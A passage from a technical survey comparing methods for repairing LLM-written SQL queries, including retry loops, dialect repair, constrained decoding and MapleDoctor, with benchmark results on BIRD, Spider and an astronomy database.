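| RED-SQL (report of violated constraints) | 62.9% | 44.2% | 19.6 million | 20,110 s |
| SafeQL, search only | 62.5% | 70.9% | 0 | 1,249 s |
| SafeQL with fallback to the model | 63.3% | 83.0% | 1.3 million | 1,653 s |

SafeQL leads RED-SQL by 0.4 points, or about six questions. Its main advantage is that its search alone gains 5.0 points without any model calls. With a stronger starting system, SafeQL raised accuracy from 64.2% to 69.4%, compared with 68.5% for the best rival. On Spider, it raised accuracy from 87.1% to 91.7%, compared with 89.1% for the best rival.

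In the table, the reduction in execution errors is a poor predictor of the gain in accuracy. RED-SQL removed barely half as many execution errors as SafeQL but gained nearly as much accuracy, probably because its constraint reports also cover mistakes in queries that run. Getting more queries to run helps somewhat, but a good part of the additional queries that ran with SafeQL were still wrong.

Weaker models gained more. On a 500-question subset of BIRD, Llama-3-8B improved by 11.6 points and GPT-4o by 4.8 points. The GPT-4o gain exceeds the 3.7 points that a perfect retry could have added in Shen and colleagues' data. The two tests differ in several ways, but the gain is most likely larger because SafeQL also repairs empty results and PostgreSQL rejects queries that SQLite would run.

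Lee and Kim's approach uses resources that a token count doesn't measure. It needs a database extension and about a gigabyte of stored embeddings and indexes for BIRD's 8 gigabytes of data. Every search step also runs a query. Each query takes a fraction of a second on benchmark databases, but a company with very large tables might not want a program trying up to 100 variations on them.

### Queries in the wrong dialect

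When the model writes SQL for the wrong database product, wrong names are a small part of the problem. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples.

- Asked for the ten best-paid employees, a system ended its Oracle query with `LIMIT 10`, as one would in MySQL. Oracle answered that the command was "not properly ended". It wants `FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY`.
- To print full names, the system passed five pieces of text to `CONCAT`. MySQL accepts any number, but the Oracle version in the test accepts two.
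- A translation program turned a SQLite query into PostgreSQL that selected distinct publication names and sorted them by number of papers. PostgreSQL refuses to sort distinct rows by something that isn't in the output.

Each of these queries has an easy fix that makes it run but return the wrong answer. Without the `LIMIT` line, the first query lists every employee. `CONCAT(first_name, last_name)` runs but omits the middle name. The third query runs if the model deletes the sorting. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic drift and argue that a model given only an error message will often change a query's meaning to make it run.

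The Dial system therefore repairs syntax and checks logic in separate steps. Before writing any SQL, the model writes a plain-language plan listing the tables to join, the filters, the calculations and the form of the output. When the database rejects a query, Dial uses the error message to look up a rule in a collection drawn from the database's manuals, and the model uses that rule to patch the query. If the patch also fails, the model diagnoses the problem using the plan.

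Once a query runs, an audit program parses it and compares its tables and joins, filters, calculations and grouping, and output with the plan. For instance, if the plan asks for orders from the last 30 days and a repair has reversed the date comparison, the query runs but fails the audit, and the model gets a report of the mismatch.

The plan is derived from the question, so this audit, unlike the plain checks, is indirectly tied to what the user asked. Zhang and colleagues call the plan an "objective gold standard", which is too generous because a model wrote it. If the manager asked about customers and the plan is to count orders, the audit will treat counting orders as correct.

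Dial's benchmark tests dialects alone, using 2,218 questions for six database products. It includes only questions whose SQL fails on at least one of the six, and it gives the model the right tables and columns. With Qwen-3-Max, a model from Alibaba, 99.21% of Dial's Oracle queries ran and 53.42% were right. The best rival that used a translation program reached 81.97% and 43.55%. If a question counts only when it succeeds on all six products, 97.33% of Dial's queries ran and 48.39% were right. Some of the failures come from the benchmark itself, because certain questions are ambiguous and the scoring accepts only one output format. Still, about half of the questions failed after Dial had removed almost every error that a database can report.

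Zhang and colleagues also switched off parts of the system. The first figure in each cell is the share of queries that ran, and the second is the share that were correct.

| Version of Dial | PostgreSQL | SQL Server | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no repair | 91.86 / 38.56 | 83.30 / 44.05 | 95.40 / 43.07 |
| Repair without the plan | 91.64 / 38.59 | 98.16 / 48.35 | 95.16 / 43.99 |
| Plan without repair | 96.98 / 43.17 | 93.21 / 44.49 | 98.35 / 43.76 |
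| Plan, repair and audit | 98.33 / 53.33 | 99.00 / 51.71 | 99.21 / 53.42 |

The second row, repair without the plan, is the closest to an ordinary loop. On SQL Server it got another 14.9% of the queries to run but raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, so fewer than a third of the newly running queries seem to have been correct. On PostgreSQL and Oracle it changed both figures by less than a point.

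With the plan, the last stage added between 7 and 10 points. On Oracle it added 9.66 points, but only 1.65% of queries had failed to run without it, so repairing rejected queries can account for at most 1.65 of those points. The rest must come from queries that already ran. The audit is the most obvious explanation, but Dial also saves its successful repairs and uses them for later questions, and the test included no version with the plan and repair but no audit. In a separate test on 300 questions, Dial took 28 seconds per question with repair and 19 seconds without it.

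### Checking while the model writes

All three systems wait for a finished query, but an older approach stops errors while the query is being written. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program can remove choices that would lead to an invalid query. Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding*, kept several partial queries at once, ran each as soon as it was complete enough to run, and dropped those that failed or returned nothing. On WikiSQL, a set of easy questions about single tables, execution errors fell from 10.70% to 0.01% and accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.8%. On a harder set of questions about flights, where the program could only filter finished queries, accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, checked the query at each token. On one Spider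 question, PICARD rejected the column name `cell_phone` as the model was writing it, because the table has `cell_number` instead. With T5-3B, a Google model that was large at the time, the share of Spider queries that failed to run fell from 12% to 2%, and accuracy on the development questions rose from 74.4% to 79.3%. On both WikiSQL and Spider, about half of the removed errors became right answers.

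Better models now make fewer of the errors this method prevents. *T5QL* (2022) found that about 20% of the SQL written by the smaller of two T5 models on Spider was invalid, compared with about 5% for the larger one. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested a modern version that allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid query and takes table and column names from the database's catalog. It raised accuracy on Spider by 13 points for a model with half a billion parameters and by about one point for a model with seven billion. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) still reports a gain on Spider for every model tested.

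The method also requires control over the model's choice of each token, so a system that calls a hosted model can use it only if the provider offers that control. Arjmandi proves that no filter of this kind can enforce rules about which users may read which columns, because a query names its columns before its tables. GRID checks those rules after the query is complete and gives the model one chance to repair any violation. With that single retry, 94.5% of the larger model's queries ran, and its accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with no constraints.

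## Five ways of repairing the same 690 wrong queries

The systems in the last section each wrote their own first queries, which makes their repair steps hard to compare. Shen and colleagues tried five repair methods on the same set of queries. They took the queries MAC-SQL had written for BIRD with GPT-3.5 and excluded questions whose reference query was wrong, which left 690 wrong queries and about 650 right ones. They used GPT-3.5 for the repairs too.

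### The trial

Every repair prompt contained the schema, the question, BIRD's hint for that question, general instructions and the query. The methods differ in which queries they send back and what else the prompt contains. NULL, in the first row, is SQL's marker for a missing value.

| Method | Queries sent back | Extra information | Fixed | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry on failure | those that don't run, return nothing or return a NULL | the error message | 75 | 4 | +71 |
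| Plain rewrite | all | none | 140 | 47 | +93 |
| Rewrite with results | all | what the query returned | 148 | 49 | +99 |
| Rewrite with results and values | all | what the query returned, and similar values that the columns do contain | 161 | 53 | +108 |
| Rewrite in two rounds | all | in the second round, instructions and worked examples for questions about a highest or lowest value | 137 | 55 | +82 |

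The four methods that rewrite everything fix about twice as many queries as the retry on failure, but they also break more than ten times as many as it does. They still come out ahead by 11 to 37 queries. However, they need at least one model call for every question, while the retry on failure sends only about a quarter of the queries back to the model.

I would not read much into the order of the four. In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, Beskorovainyi (2026) sent the same BIRD prompts to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models twice, and at least 0.2% to 2.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. In a trial of this size, 2.5% is more than 30 queries. I would take the gap between 4 broken queries and 47 more seriously.

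The trial supplies every rate in the first section's formula. The retry on failure flags 47.0% of the wrong queries, or 324, and fixes 23.1% of those. Of all the queries it flags, 95.9% are wrong, so it must also flag about 14 right ones, and it breaks 4 of them. With a starting accuracy of about 0.487, the formula becomes

0.487 + 0.513 · 0.470 · 0.231 − 0.487 · 0.021 · 0.29 ≈ 0.540.

If the retry had fixed every wrong query the checks flagged, it would have reached 0.728, but in this trial it left most of them wrong. The error messages don't seem to have helped much. The retry on failure fixed 23.3% of the wrong queries it flagged, and the best of the four blanket rewrites fixed the same share of all the wrong queries, though flagged queries may be harder to fix than the rest.

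In *MAGIC*, Askari, Poelitz and Tang (2025) tested how much accuracy would improve with better detection alone. They took the queries DIN-SQL had written for BIRD with GPT-4 and used the reference answers to send back exactly the wrong ones, which no live system can do. They compared this with sending back only the queries that failed to run, and with sending back every query. They also tested three sets of repair instructions: MAC-SQL's, DIN-SQL's, and a checklist their own program had compiled from mistakes on BIRD's training questions. Accuracy without repair was 56.52%.

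| Instructions | Only wrong queries | Only queries that fail to run | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-SQL | 56.60% | 56.58% | 46.14% |
| DIN-SQL | 57.76% | 56.98% | 55.80% |
| Compiled checklist | 59.13% | 57.32% | 58.55% |

Even with perfect detection, the best instructions raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, which means GPT-4 fixed about 6% of the wrong queries. Sending MAC-SQL's instructions with every query lowered accuracy by more than ten points. MAC-SQL itself uses them only after a failure, and a model that receives them with a correct query probably looks for a fault. Accuracy fell from 63.14% to 47.80% on the simple questions, where most first attempts were right, but by only three points on the challenging ones.

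### Which errors the methods removed

Shen and colleagues also read the repaired queries and labelled their errors, as they had for the first attempts. The counts after repair include any errors the repair introduced.

| Errors | Before | Retry on failure | Plain rewrite | With results | With results and values | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | 96 | 29 | 60 | 46 | 44 | 59 |
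| Logic and convention | 96 | 68 | 52 | 55 | 46 | 50 |
| Semantic | 304 | 275 | 221 | 232 | 232 | 228 |
| Unclassified or miscellaneous | 290 | 285 | 308 | 293 | 291 | 317 |
| All | 786 | 657 | 641 | 626 | 613 | 654 |

Feedback from the database helps most with the errors that the database reports. The three methods that include this feedback removed 52% to 70% of the syntax and schema errors, compared with about 38% for the two that don't.

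Retrying only on failure removed just 9.5% of the semantic errors. The blanket rewrites removed 23.7% to 27.3% because they had the model recheck queries that had run without an error message. They also fixed all 15 cases of `=` in place of `IN`, but they did almost nothing for integer division, where every method left at least five of the six errors.

Information relevant to a particular type of error helped repair it. A prompt that listed similar values from the columns removed 44% of the searches for values that a column can't contain, while the other methods removed 24% to 32%.

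Unclassified errors, most of which need a complete rewrite, increased under all four blanket methods. They rose from 290 to 293 and 291 under the two methods that show the model its query's results, to 308 under the plain rewrite, and to 317 under the two-round rewrite. Some repairs removed a simple error but produced a worse query.

### How a repair goes wrong

The method that supplies column values broke 53 (8.1%) of the correct queries. One of these searched for "Maryland". The repair prompt listed "Maryland" as a valid value in the city column but omitted that it is also valid in the state column. The model followed the prompt and produced a wrong query.

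The shop example shows why no check would catch this. Suppose `customers` also had a `city` column, and a clerk had typed "TX" into it for Ben. The correct query filters on `state = 'TX'` and returns 2. A prompt that mentions "TX" only as a value of `city` may lead the model to write `city = 'TX'`, which matches only Ben and returns 1. The new query runs, and the answer looks reasonable. It also passes a test for conditions that match nothing, because the hint came from values in the column and the condition therefore matches at least one row.

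This method broke 8.1% of the correct queries. Of that, 2.3 percentage points became semantic errors and 3.4 became unclassified errors, the two kinds a later check is least likely to catch.

A failed repair can also turn a query that raises an error into one that runs but returns the wrong answer. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIRD. The question asks for the monthly average number of schools that opened in Alameda County in 1980 under elementary school districts. The first query contained `AVG(COUNT(...))`, which SQL doesn't allow, and SQLite returned the error "misuse of aggregate function COUNT()". Qwen2.5-Coder removed the error by deleting the `AVG`. The query then ran, but it returned a list of monthly counts instead of one average.

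The loop accepts any rewrite that runs, as it did with `region` in the shop, and many of these rewrites are wrong. In Beskorovainyi's test of the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model, the database rejected 114 queries. After up to two retries, 26 were right, at most 24 still failed to run, and the other 64 or more ran but returned a wrong answer. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, the model used error messages to get 234 of 306 failing queries to run, but the number of correct answers rose by only about 83, so nearly two-thirds of the newly running queries were still wrong. A manager who would ask somebody about an error message will probably use a wrong number without asking.

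Guo and colleagues try to prevent this by checking each rewrite before accepting it. Their program, Post-SQLFix, parses the query, lists the rules it violates, and works out which edits could fix the violations. It accepts a rewrite only if the number of violations falls, no fixed violation returns, and nothing outside the permitted edits has changed. In one case the model added a missing join but dropped the `WHERE` clause. The rewrite would have run and returned the district of every account, so the program rejected it and asked the model again. Without this check, accuracy on BIRD fell from 52.87% to 52.00%.

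The gate preserves whatever was in the first query, including its mistakes. In the schools example, Post-SQLFix kept the `AVG` and moved the count into a subquery. But neither the first query nor the accepted repair restricts the results to Alameda County, so the average covers schools in every county in the data. It also leaves out months in which no school opened. Guo and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover whether a query matches what the user meant.

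### MapleDoctor

Shen and colleagues concluded that a repair step should change a query only when it has a definite reason to. Their program, MapleDoctor, follows that principle. It uses fixed rules to find errors and, where it can, to repair them, and it sends the remaining errors to the model. *A Study of In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025), the first version of their paper, calls the program MapleRepair.

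1. If the query doesn't run, the tool identifies the error from keywords in the database's message. It replaces functions that SQLite lacks from a prepared table, corrects misspelt names and misused aliases, and adds missing joins. When a column belongs to another table, the model gets the error message.
2. Once the query runs, the tool looks for the three logic errors and repairs them with fixed edits: it adds a type conversion to a division, turns `=` into `IN`, or excludes missing values before a sort.
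3. It compares the values that the query searches for with the values in the column. It also tests whether the columns in a join belong together.
4. It looks for an empty result or a single row of NULL.
5. It checks the form of the output, such as the columns that the question asks for.
6. The model gets one call to deal with everything still on the list, with a description of each problem and the relevant data.

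The join test in step 3 assumes that two columns that belong together share values. Suppose a query on the shop's database joins the tables on `o.order_id = c.customer_id`. The order numbers run from 101 to 106 and the customer numbers from 1 to 4. No value appears in both columns, so the tool flags the join. The correct pair, `o.customer_id` and `c.customer_id`, shares 1, 2 and 4, so it passes.

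If the shop had numbered its orders from 1, the wrong join would also have passed. The test can also flag a correct query, such as one that joins customers to a refunds table before anyone has asked for a refund. In the queries from the trial, it found 3 joins or comparisons of this kind, while the hand labels listed 6.

In those same queries, MapleDoctor's detectors found 293 errors that can be detected without knowing the question. After its repairs, 75 remained, compared with 170 to 206 after the five basic methods. Predefined edits repaired 136 of the errors, and the model call repaired about half of the other 157. These counts favor MapleDoctor because they come from its own detectors, so the number of right answers is a fairer measure. By that measure, MapleDoctor fixed 131 queries and broke 8.

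Shen and colleagues then ran it on the queries from all ten combinations of system, model and benchmark in their error study and compared it with each system's own repair step.

| Source of the queries | Own repair step: fixed / broken | MapleDoctor: fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|
| MAC-SQL (four runs) | 110 / 7 | 271 / 33 |
| DIN-SQL (two runs) | 99 / 150 | 184 / 17 |
| CHESS (two runs) | 182 / 13 | 227 / 15 |
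| DEA-SQL (two runs) | 33 / 80 | 45 / 10 |
| All ten | 424 / 250 | 727 / 75 |

DIN-SQL and DEA-SQL account for 230 of the 250 queries that the systems' own repair steps broke. Both ask the model to review every query without showing it what the database returned. On BIRD, DIN-SQL's step fixed 61 queries and broke 113, leaving fewer correct queries than before. MapleDoctor is riskier than MAC-SQL's cautious step, breaking 33 queries compared with 7, but it fixed 161 more.

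MapleDoctor made fewer fixes for each query it broke when the queries came from the better model. On queries from GPT-3.5, it fixed 622 and broke 46, or about 14 fixes for each break. On queries from GPT-4o, it fixed 105 and broke 29, or fewer than 4 fixes for each break. A better model leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct queries that the rules can break.

The model was involved in 72 of the 75 mis-repairs, and fixed edits caused the other 3. Typically, a detector flags something that isn't wrong, the prompt describes the supposed error, and the model changes the query to fix it. In 17 cases, the model added a type conversion to a text column whose values looked like numbers. In 9, it dropped a column that the user had asked for. In other cases, it replaced a correct search value with one the detector had recommended, or turned a search for a maximum into a sort that keeps one row,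 which can lose ties.

MapleDoctor takes an average of 1.2 seconds per query, including 1.1 for the model. The retry on failure takes 1.0 seconds, and the blanket rewrites take 3.5 to 8.0. The paper's introduction lists the delay of the five basic methods as 1.03 to 3.82 times, a different measurement that doesn't convert into these seconds.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-way trial on a model released in 2026. Shen and colleagues extended it to four open models and to questions outside their first study. The newest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, is from 2025. Its results on unused questions from BIRD and Spider, and on a harder set called ScienceBenchmark, are less favorable to MapleDoctor.

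| Method, with Qwen3-14B | BIRD: fixed / broken | Spider: fixed / broken | ScienceBenchmark: fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry on failure | 29 / 6 | 13 / 1 | 22 / 1 |
| Rewrite with results | 53 / 21 | 81 / 33 | 38 / 14 |
| MapleDoctor | 53 / 25 | 65 / 5 | 19 / 11 |

MapleDoctor clearly does best on Spider. On BIRD it does slightly worse than a rewrite that shows the model the query's results, and on ScienceBenchmark it gains 8 queries, compared with 21 for a plain retry on failure. With a weaker model, blanket rewriting can also break more queries than it fixes. With Mistral-Nemo on Spider, the four methods each fixed 71 to 85 queries and broke 134 to 146.

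Beskorovainyi's study comes closest to replicating the simplest loop, which retries only when the database reports an error or times out. The study covers all 1,534 BIRD questions, though its models date from 2023 and 2024. The loop can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the table has no column for broken queries.

| Model | Accuracy before | Queries sent back | Fixed | Share fixed | Gain in points |
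|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 26.27% | 622 | 68 | 10.9% | 4.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.09% | 392 | 57 | 14.5% | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.63% | 283 | 35 | 12.4% | 2.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 52.02% | 144 | 24 | 16.7% | 1.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.69% | 77 | 21 | 27.3% | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 54.89% | 114 | 26 | 22.8% | 1.69 |

Stronger models repair a larger share of their failures but have far fewer of them, so they gain less from retries. The 22.8% for the largest Qwen model is close to the 23.1% that Shen and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. The Qwen figure might be a little higher with a better prompt, since Beskorovainyi's retry leaves out BIRD's hint. After the retries, 95% of the Qwen model's remaining wrong queries ran without errors.

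Results for newer models come from loops that differ in other ways. In *SQL Query Engine* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 49.0% on 437 BIRD questions moved to PostgreSQL. That loop also treats an empty result as a failure. Many of BIRD's reference queries return nothing on some databases, so the loop often sends correct queries back for repair. With only one retry, the repairs added noise, and the loop needed more rounds to recover. When Guo and colleagues retried 85 queries that had returned nothing, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, or about three questions.

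With GPT-OSS-120B making the repairs, Guo and colleagues measured 48.04% for bare error messages and 53.19% for their rule-guided method. The model also produced 15 edits that went beyond what the rules allowed, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 2. The strongest model with a published before-and-after figure is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on BIRD Jain and Shrivastava raised from 64.92% to 72.03%. Their loop also gives the model feedback on whether the query follows from the question, so the seven-point gain can't be attributed to error messages alone.

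## An astronomy database queried by thirteen models

Most of the evidence so far comes from older models and from benchmark databases small enough to answer almost any query quickly. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026) tested a single retry with thirteen models, some from 2026, on a large scientific database in real use.

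The database belongs to ALeRCE (Automatic Learning for the Rapid Classification of Events), a Chilean-led project. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California, photographs the sky repeatedly and sends an alert when something changes. ALeRCE groups these alerts by object and uses machine learning to estimate what each object is, such as a supernova or a variable star. ALeRCE has more than 27,000 users in 139 countries, and the planned assistant would spare them from writing SQL.

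The database runs on PostgreSQL and has 25 tables and 304 columns. According to ALeRCE's *Database* page, the `object` table holds summary statistics for each object, and the `detection` table holds the measurements made over time. The `probability` table holds the probability each ALeRCE classifier assigns to each class of object.

Ten astronomers wrote 89 of the 110 questions, and the other 21 came from ALeRCE's workshops. An SQL expert prepared the reference queries. The team used 58 questions to develop the prompts and kept 52 for the test: 32 simple, 10 medium and 10 hard. Difficulty depends on the number of tables and nested queries the answer needs. One simple question asks for objects that are probably young stars, judging by how their brightness changes. Its reference query filters the `probability` table on four conditions: the classifier, the class, a probability above 0.7, and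 `ranking = 1`, which keeps only the class the classifier rates highest for each object.

The models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex), Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). All three companies have since released stronger models.

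### Writing the query and retrying it

The team compared two ways of writing the first query. In direct prompting, the model gets the question, the schema and some background, and writes the query in one go. The step-by-step pipeline divides the work:

1. The model picks the tables it needs, then picks the columns of each table in a separate call.
2. It classifies the question as simple, medium or hard.
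3. If the question is simple, it writes the query. Otherwise it first writes a plan and then a query that follows the plan.

Both methods end by running the query in PostgreSQL and, if it reports an error, giving the model one chance to rewrite the query. The system has no separate syntax or schema check, and a query that returns nothing counts as a success.

The retry prompt has the usual contents, with the schema limited to the chosen tables. The rest of the prompt has three versions, depending on the error. The first is for queries that exceeded ALeRCE's two-minute limit, and contains an instruction to make the query faster and advice on how. The second is for queries that use tables, columns or functions that don't exist. The third is for all other errors, such as syntax errors and mismatched data types.

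### The perfect-match score

Execution accuracy marks an answer wrong for one extra column, even though an astronomer would hardly mind it. Estévez and colleagues therefore score rows and columns separately.

For rows, they compare the identifiers in the result, usually object names, with those in the reference result. Precision is the share of returned identifiers that belong in the answer, and recall is the share of expected identifiers that the query returned. An answer scores 1 if both are exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. For columns, only recall has to be 1, so extra columns do no harm. The perfect-match rate is the average over all questions and all runs:

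PM = (1 / (n_queries · n_runs)) · Σ N(k, l),

where N(k, l) is the score of question k in run l. There were ten runs.

Suppose the shop's manager asks for the names of the Texan customers who ordered last month. The right answer is Ana and Ben. A query that returns Ana, Ben and Dev has a recall of 1 but a precision of two-thirds, so its row score is 0. A query that returns Ana and Ben but lists Ana three times, once for each order, should still score 1, because the method compares sets of identifiers. The row score can therefore miss errors that a user would notice.

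Models also tend to rename output columns, for example from `dist` to `distance`. The team parses each query to recover the original names, so renaming doesn't lower the column score.

The comparisons below use the row score because the published column scores are less reliable. For Claude Opus 4.6 with the pipeline and the retry, one table gives a column score of 0.31 on hard questions, while another table and the abstract give 0.49.

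### Claude Opus 4.6

The team ranked Claude Opus 4.6 with the step-by-step pipeline first. Its row scores follow, along with the number of right answers per run, summed from those scores.

| Questions | Direct, no retry | Direct, retry | Pipeline, no retry | Pipeline, retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (32) | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Medium (10) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Hard (10) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
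| Right answers out of 52 | 33.5 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 41.3 |

On the simple questions, the retry fixed three queries with direct prompting and one with the pipeline. Over the whole test it added 10 percentage points to direct prompting and 4 to the pipeline.

The retry fixed about 29% of the wrong queries from direct prompting and 17% of those from the pipeline. The retry on failure fixed 11% of all wrong queries in Shen and colleagues' trial with GPT-3.5, and under 4% for the largest Qwen model that Beskorovainyi tested. The retry fixed a larger share for a much stronger model on the astronomy database than for weaker models on BIRD because the stronger model still wrote many queries that failed to run.

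The retry alone added 5.3 right answers to direct prompting, bringing it to 38.8, and the pipeline alone added 5.6, bringing it to 39.1. Together they added only 7.8, probably because planning prevents some of the errors that the retry would otherwise repair.

### Queries that run out of time

The vast majority of the execution errors with Claude Opus 4.6 were timeouts. The few others included undefined tables and columns, and a nested query that returned several rows where PostgreSQL allows only one. The retry got rid of all of these except one undefined column.

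Timeouts hardly appear in the earlier studies because their databases are small enough that even a careless query finishes, and the benchmark scores whatever it returns. ALeRCE's server stops a query after two minutes. If an astronomer asks for every measurement of the probable young stars, and the model joins `detection` to `probability` but leaves out the conditions on the class and the classifier, the database has to match the measurements of every object in the survey. That query would still pass both a parser and a schema check.

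Estévez and colleagues list three causes of timeouts: the model omits a condition that would limit the amount of data, misreads the request and writes a wrong condition, or puts a condition in the wrong part of a nested query. All three can be errors of meaning that also slow the query down. In the earlier benchmarks, many such queries would have finished and become silent errors. Here the tables are big enough that some of them time out, which exposes mistakes an ordinary loop would miss.

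Adding a row limit doesn't always help. Rubin Observatory's *TAP and ADQL tips*, written for a different sky database, warns that the database applies the conditions first, then sorts all the matching rows, even if there are thousands, and only then keeps the top few.

The error message is also less useful than most because a timeout doesn't identify the slow part of the query, whereas an unknown-column error names the column. The retry prompt makes up for this with advice specific to ALeRCE. It tells the model to check that any dates are in a reasonable range, to consider nested queries, and to make sure `ranking = 1` is set when a query joins another table to `probability`. It also asks for at least three conditions on `probability`, and more if necessary.

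Some rewrites that follow this advice are safe. A nested query can select the few relevant objects first and then fetch their measurements, which returns the same rows in less time. Adding a condition that the user asked for but the query left out makes the query both faster and more accurate.

The riskier rewrite adds a condition that the user did not ask for. Suppose a user asks for objects with at least a 30% chance of being young stars. A classifier might give one object a 45% chance of being a blazar (a kind of active galaxy) and a 35% chance of being a young star. The object belongs in the answer, but `ranking = 1` removes it because young star is only its second most likely class. The prompt makes an exception when the user specifies otherwise, so a good model might avoid this mistake. If it doesn't, the query now finishes in time but returns an incomplete list, which the astronomer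 has no reason to doubt.

A timed-out query counts as wrong in this test, so the retry could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The published row scores never fall after a retry, for any model or method. In practice, the user waits two minutes for the first query to fail, and up to two more if the rewrite is also too slow.

### Errors that the retry never sees

With the pipeline and the retry, Claude Opus 4.6 still got about 11 of the 52 questions wrong in each run, and 10 of those were medium or hard. Some were timeouts that the retry hadn't fixed. The others were what Estévez and colleagues call semantic errors, which are queries that run but do not reliably return the intended result. Their term is broader than the sense used earlier because it includes confusing two columns with similar names. They state that the retry does not correct these errors.

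On the medium questions, the pipeline chose the right columns 72% of the time but the right rows only 44% of the time. Estévez and colleagues explain that choosing columns mostly means matching words in the question to names in the schema. Getting the rows exactly right requires every join and filter to be correct, and a wrong filter produces no error message.

### The other twelve models

The same sum for every model gives the number of questions with the right rows, out of 52, before and after the retry.

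| Model | Direct: before → after | Pipeline: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.5 → 38.8 | 39.1 → 41.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.7 → 38.7 | 36.9 → 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.0 → 35.0 | 35.0 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.1 → 35.2 | 34.5 → 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 → 36.0 | 30.0 → 32.0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 29.4 → 32.6 | 33.8 → 35.0 |
| GPT-5 | 31.0 → 33.0 | 33.0 → 34.8 |
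| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.0 → 30.2 | 33.4 → 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7 → 32.2 | 31.1 → 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.3 → 33.3 | 31.2 → 32.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.4 → 33.1 | 29.2 → 31.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.6 → 32.4 | 31.5 → 31.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.9 → 31.8 | 30.3 → 31.7 |

The retry helped every model with both methods. On average, it added 2.8 right answers (5 points) to direct prompting and 1.6 (3 points) to the pipeline. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing, while GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, gained the most with the pipeline.

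In Beskorovainyi's test on BIRD, the retry generally added fewer points for stronger models, but that pattern doesn't appear here. With direct prompting, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 started highest and gained 4.0 and 5.3 correct answers from the retry, more than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which started near the bottom. Newer models have largely stopped inventing column names, but on this evidence they still write queries that are too slow for a large database.

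The abstract claims that the pipeline consistently beats direct prompting, but its row score after the retry was higher for seven models and lower for six, though by only 0.1 of a question for GPT-4.1. The pipeline compares better on column scores, particularly for simple questions.

### The price of a retry, and of worked examples

Running all 52 questions once through the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2.87, including $0.09 (about 3%) for the retry. With direct prompting, the total was $1.55 and the retry cost $0.13.

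Without the retry, switching from direct prompting to the pipeline added 5.6 right answers and cost $1.36 more. Adding the retry to direct prompting added 5.3 right answers for $0.13, so the retry is the better first addition on a limited budget.

For the six best models, the retry accounted for 3% to 21% of the total cost and never cost more than $0.13 per run. These figures cover only the model's fees, not the waiting time or the load on ALeRCE's server. A data warehouse that charges for the data it reads would also bill for the failed query.

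The choice of model affected the price more than any stage did. Gemini 3 Flash with direct prompting and the retry got 38.7 questions right for $0.30, about a tenth of the price of the best setup, which got 41.3 right.

The team also tried adding solved examples to the prompt. Their most successful method hides the details of each question, such as object names, numbers, months and classes, then uses embeddings to find the three solved questions with the most similar wording. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and direct prompting, these examples changed the scores as follows.

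| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | No examples | Three similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, rows | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Medium, rows | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Hard, rows | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Simple, columns | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Medium, columns | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Hard, columns | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The examples raised the number of right answers from 35.3 to 40.9 per run, a gain of 5.6, compared with 4.1 from the retry. The two gains seem to add together, because this model's row scores without examples match its scores after the retry. Examples can help with queries that run but return the wrong rows, which a retry never changes. Three examples chosen at random added only about two right answers.

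Claude Opus 4.6 did not benefit in the same way. With the pipeline, adding three similar examples lowered its row score from 0.44 to 0.30 on medium questions and from 0.97 to 0.94 on simple ones, and left it about the same on hard ones. Estévez and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps the model was already following a good plan and the examples led it to write queries that only looked similar. Examples are therefore worth testing with each model, whereas the retry did not lower any model's row score.

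### Twenty difficult questions

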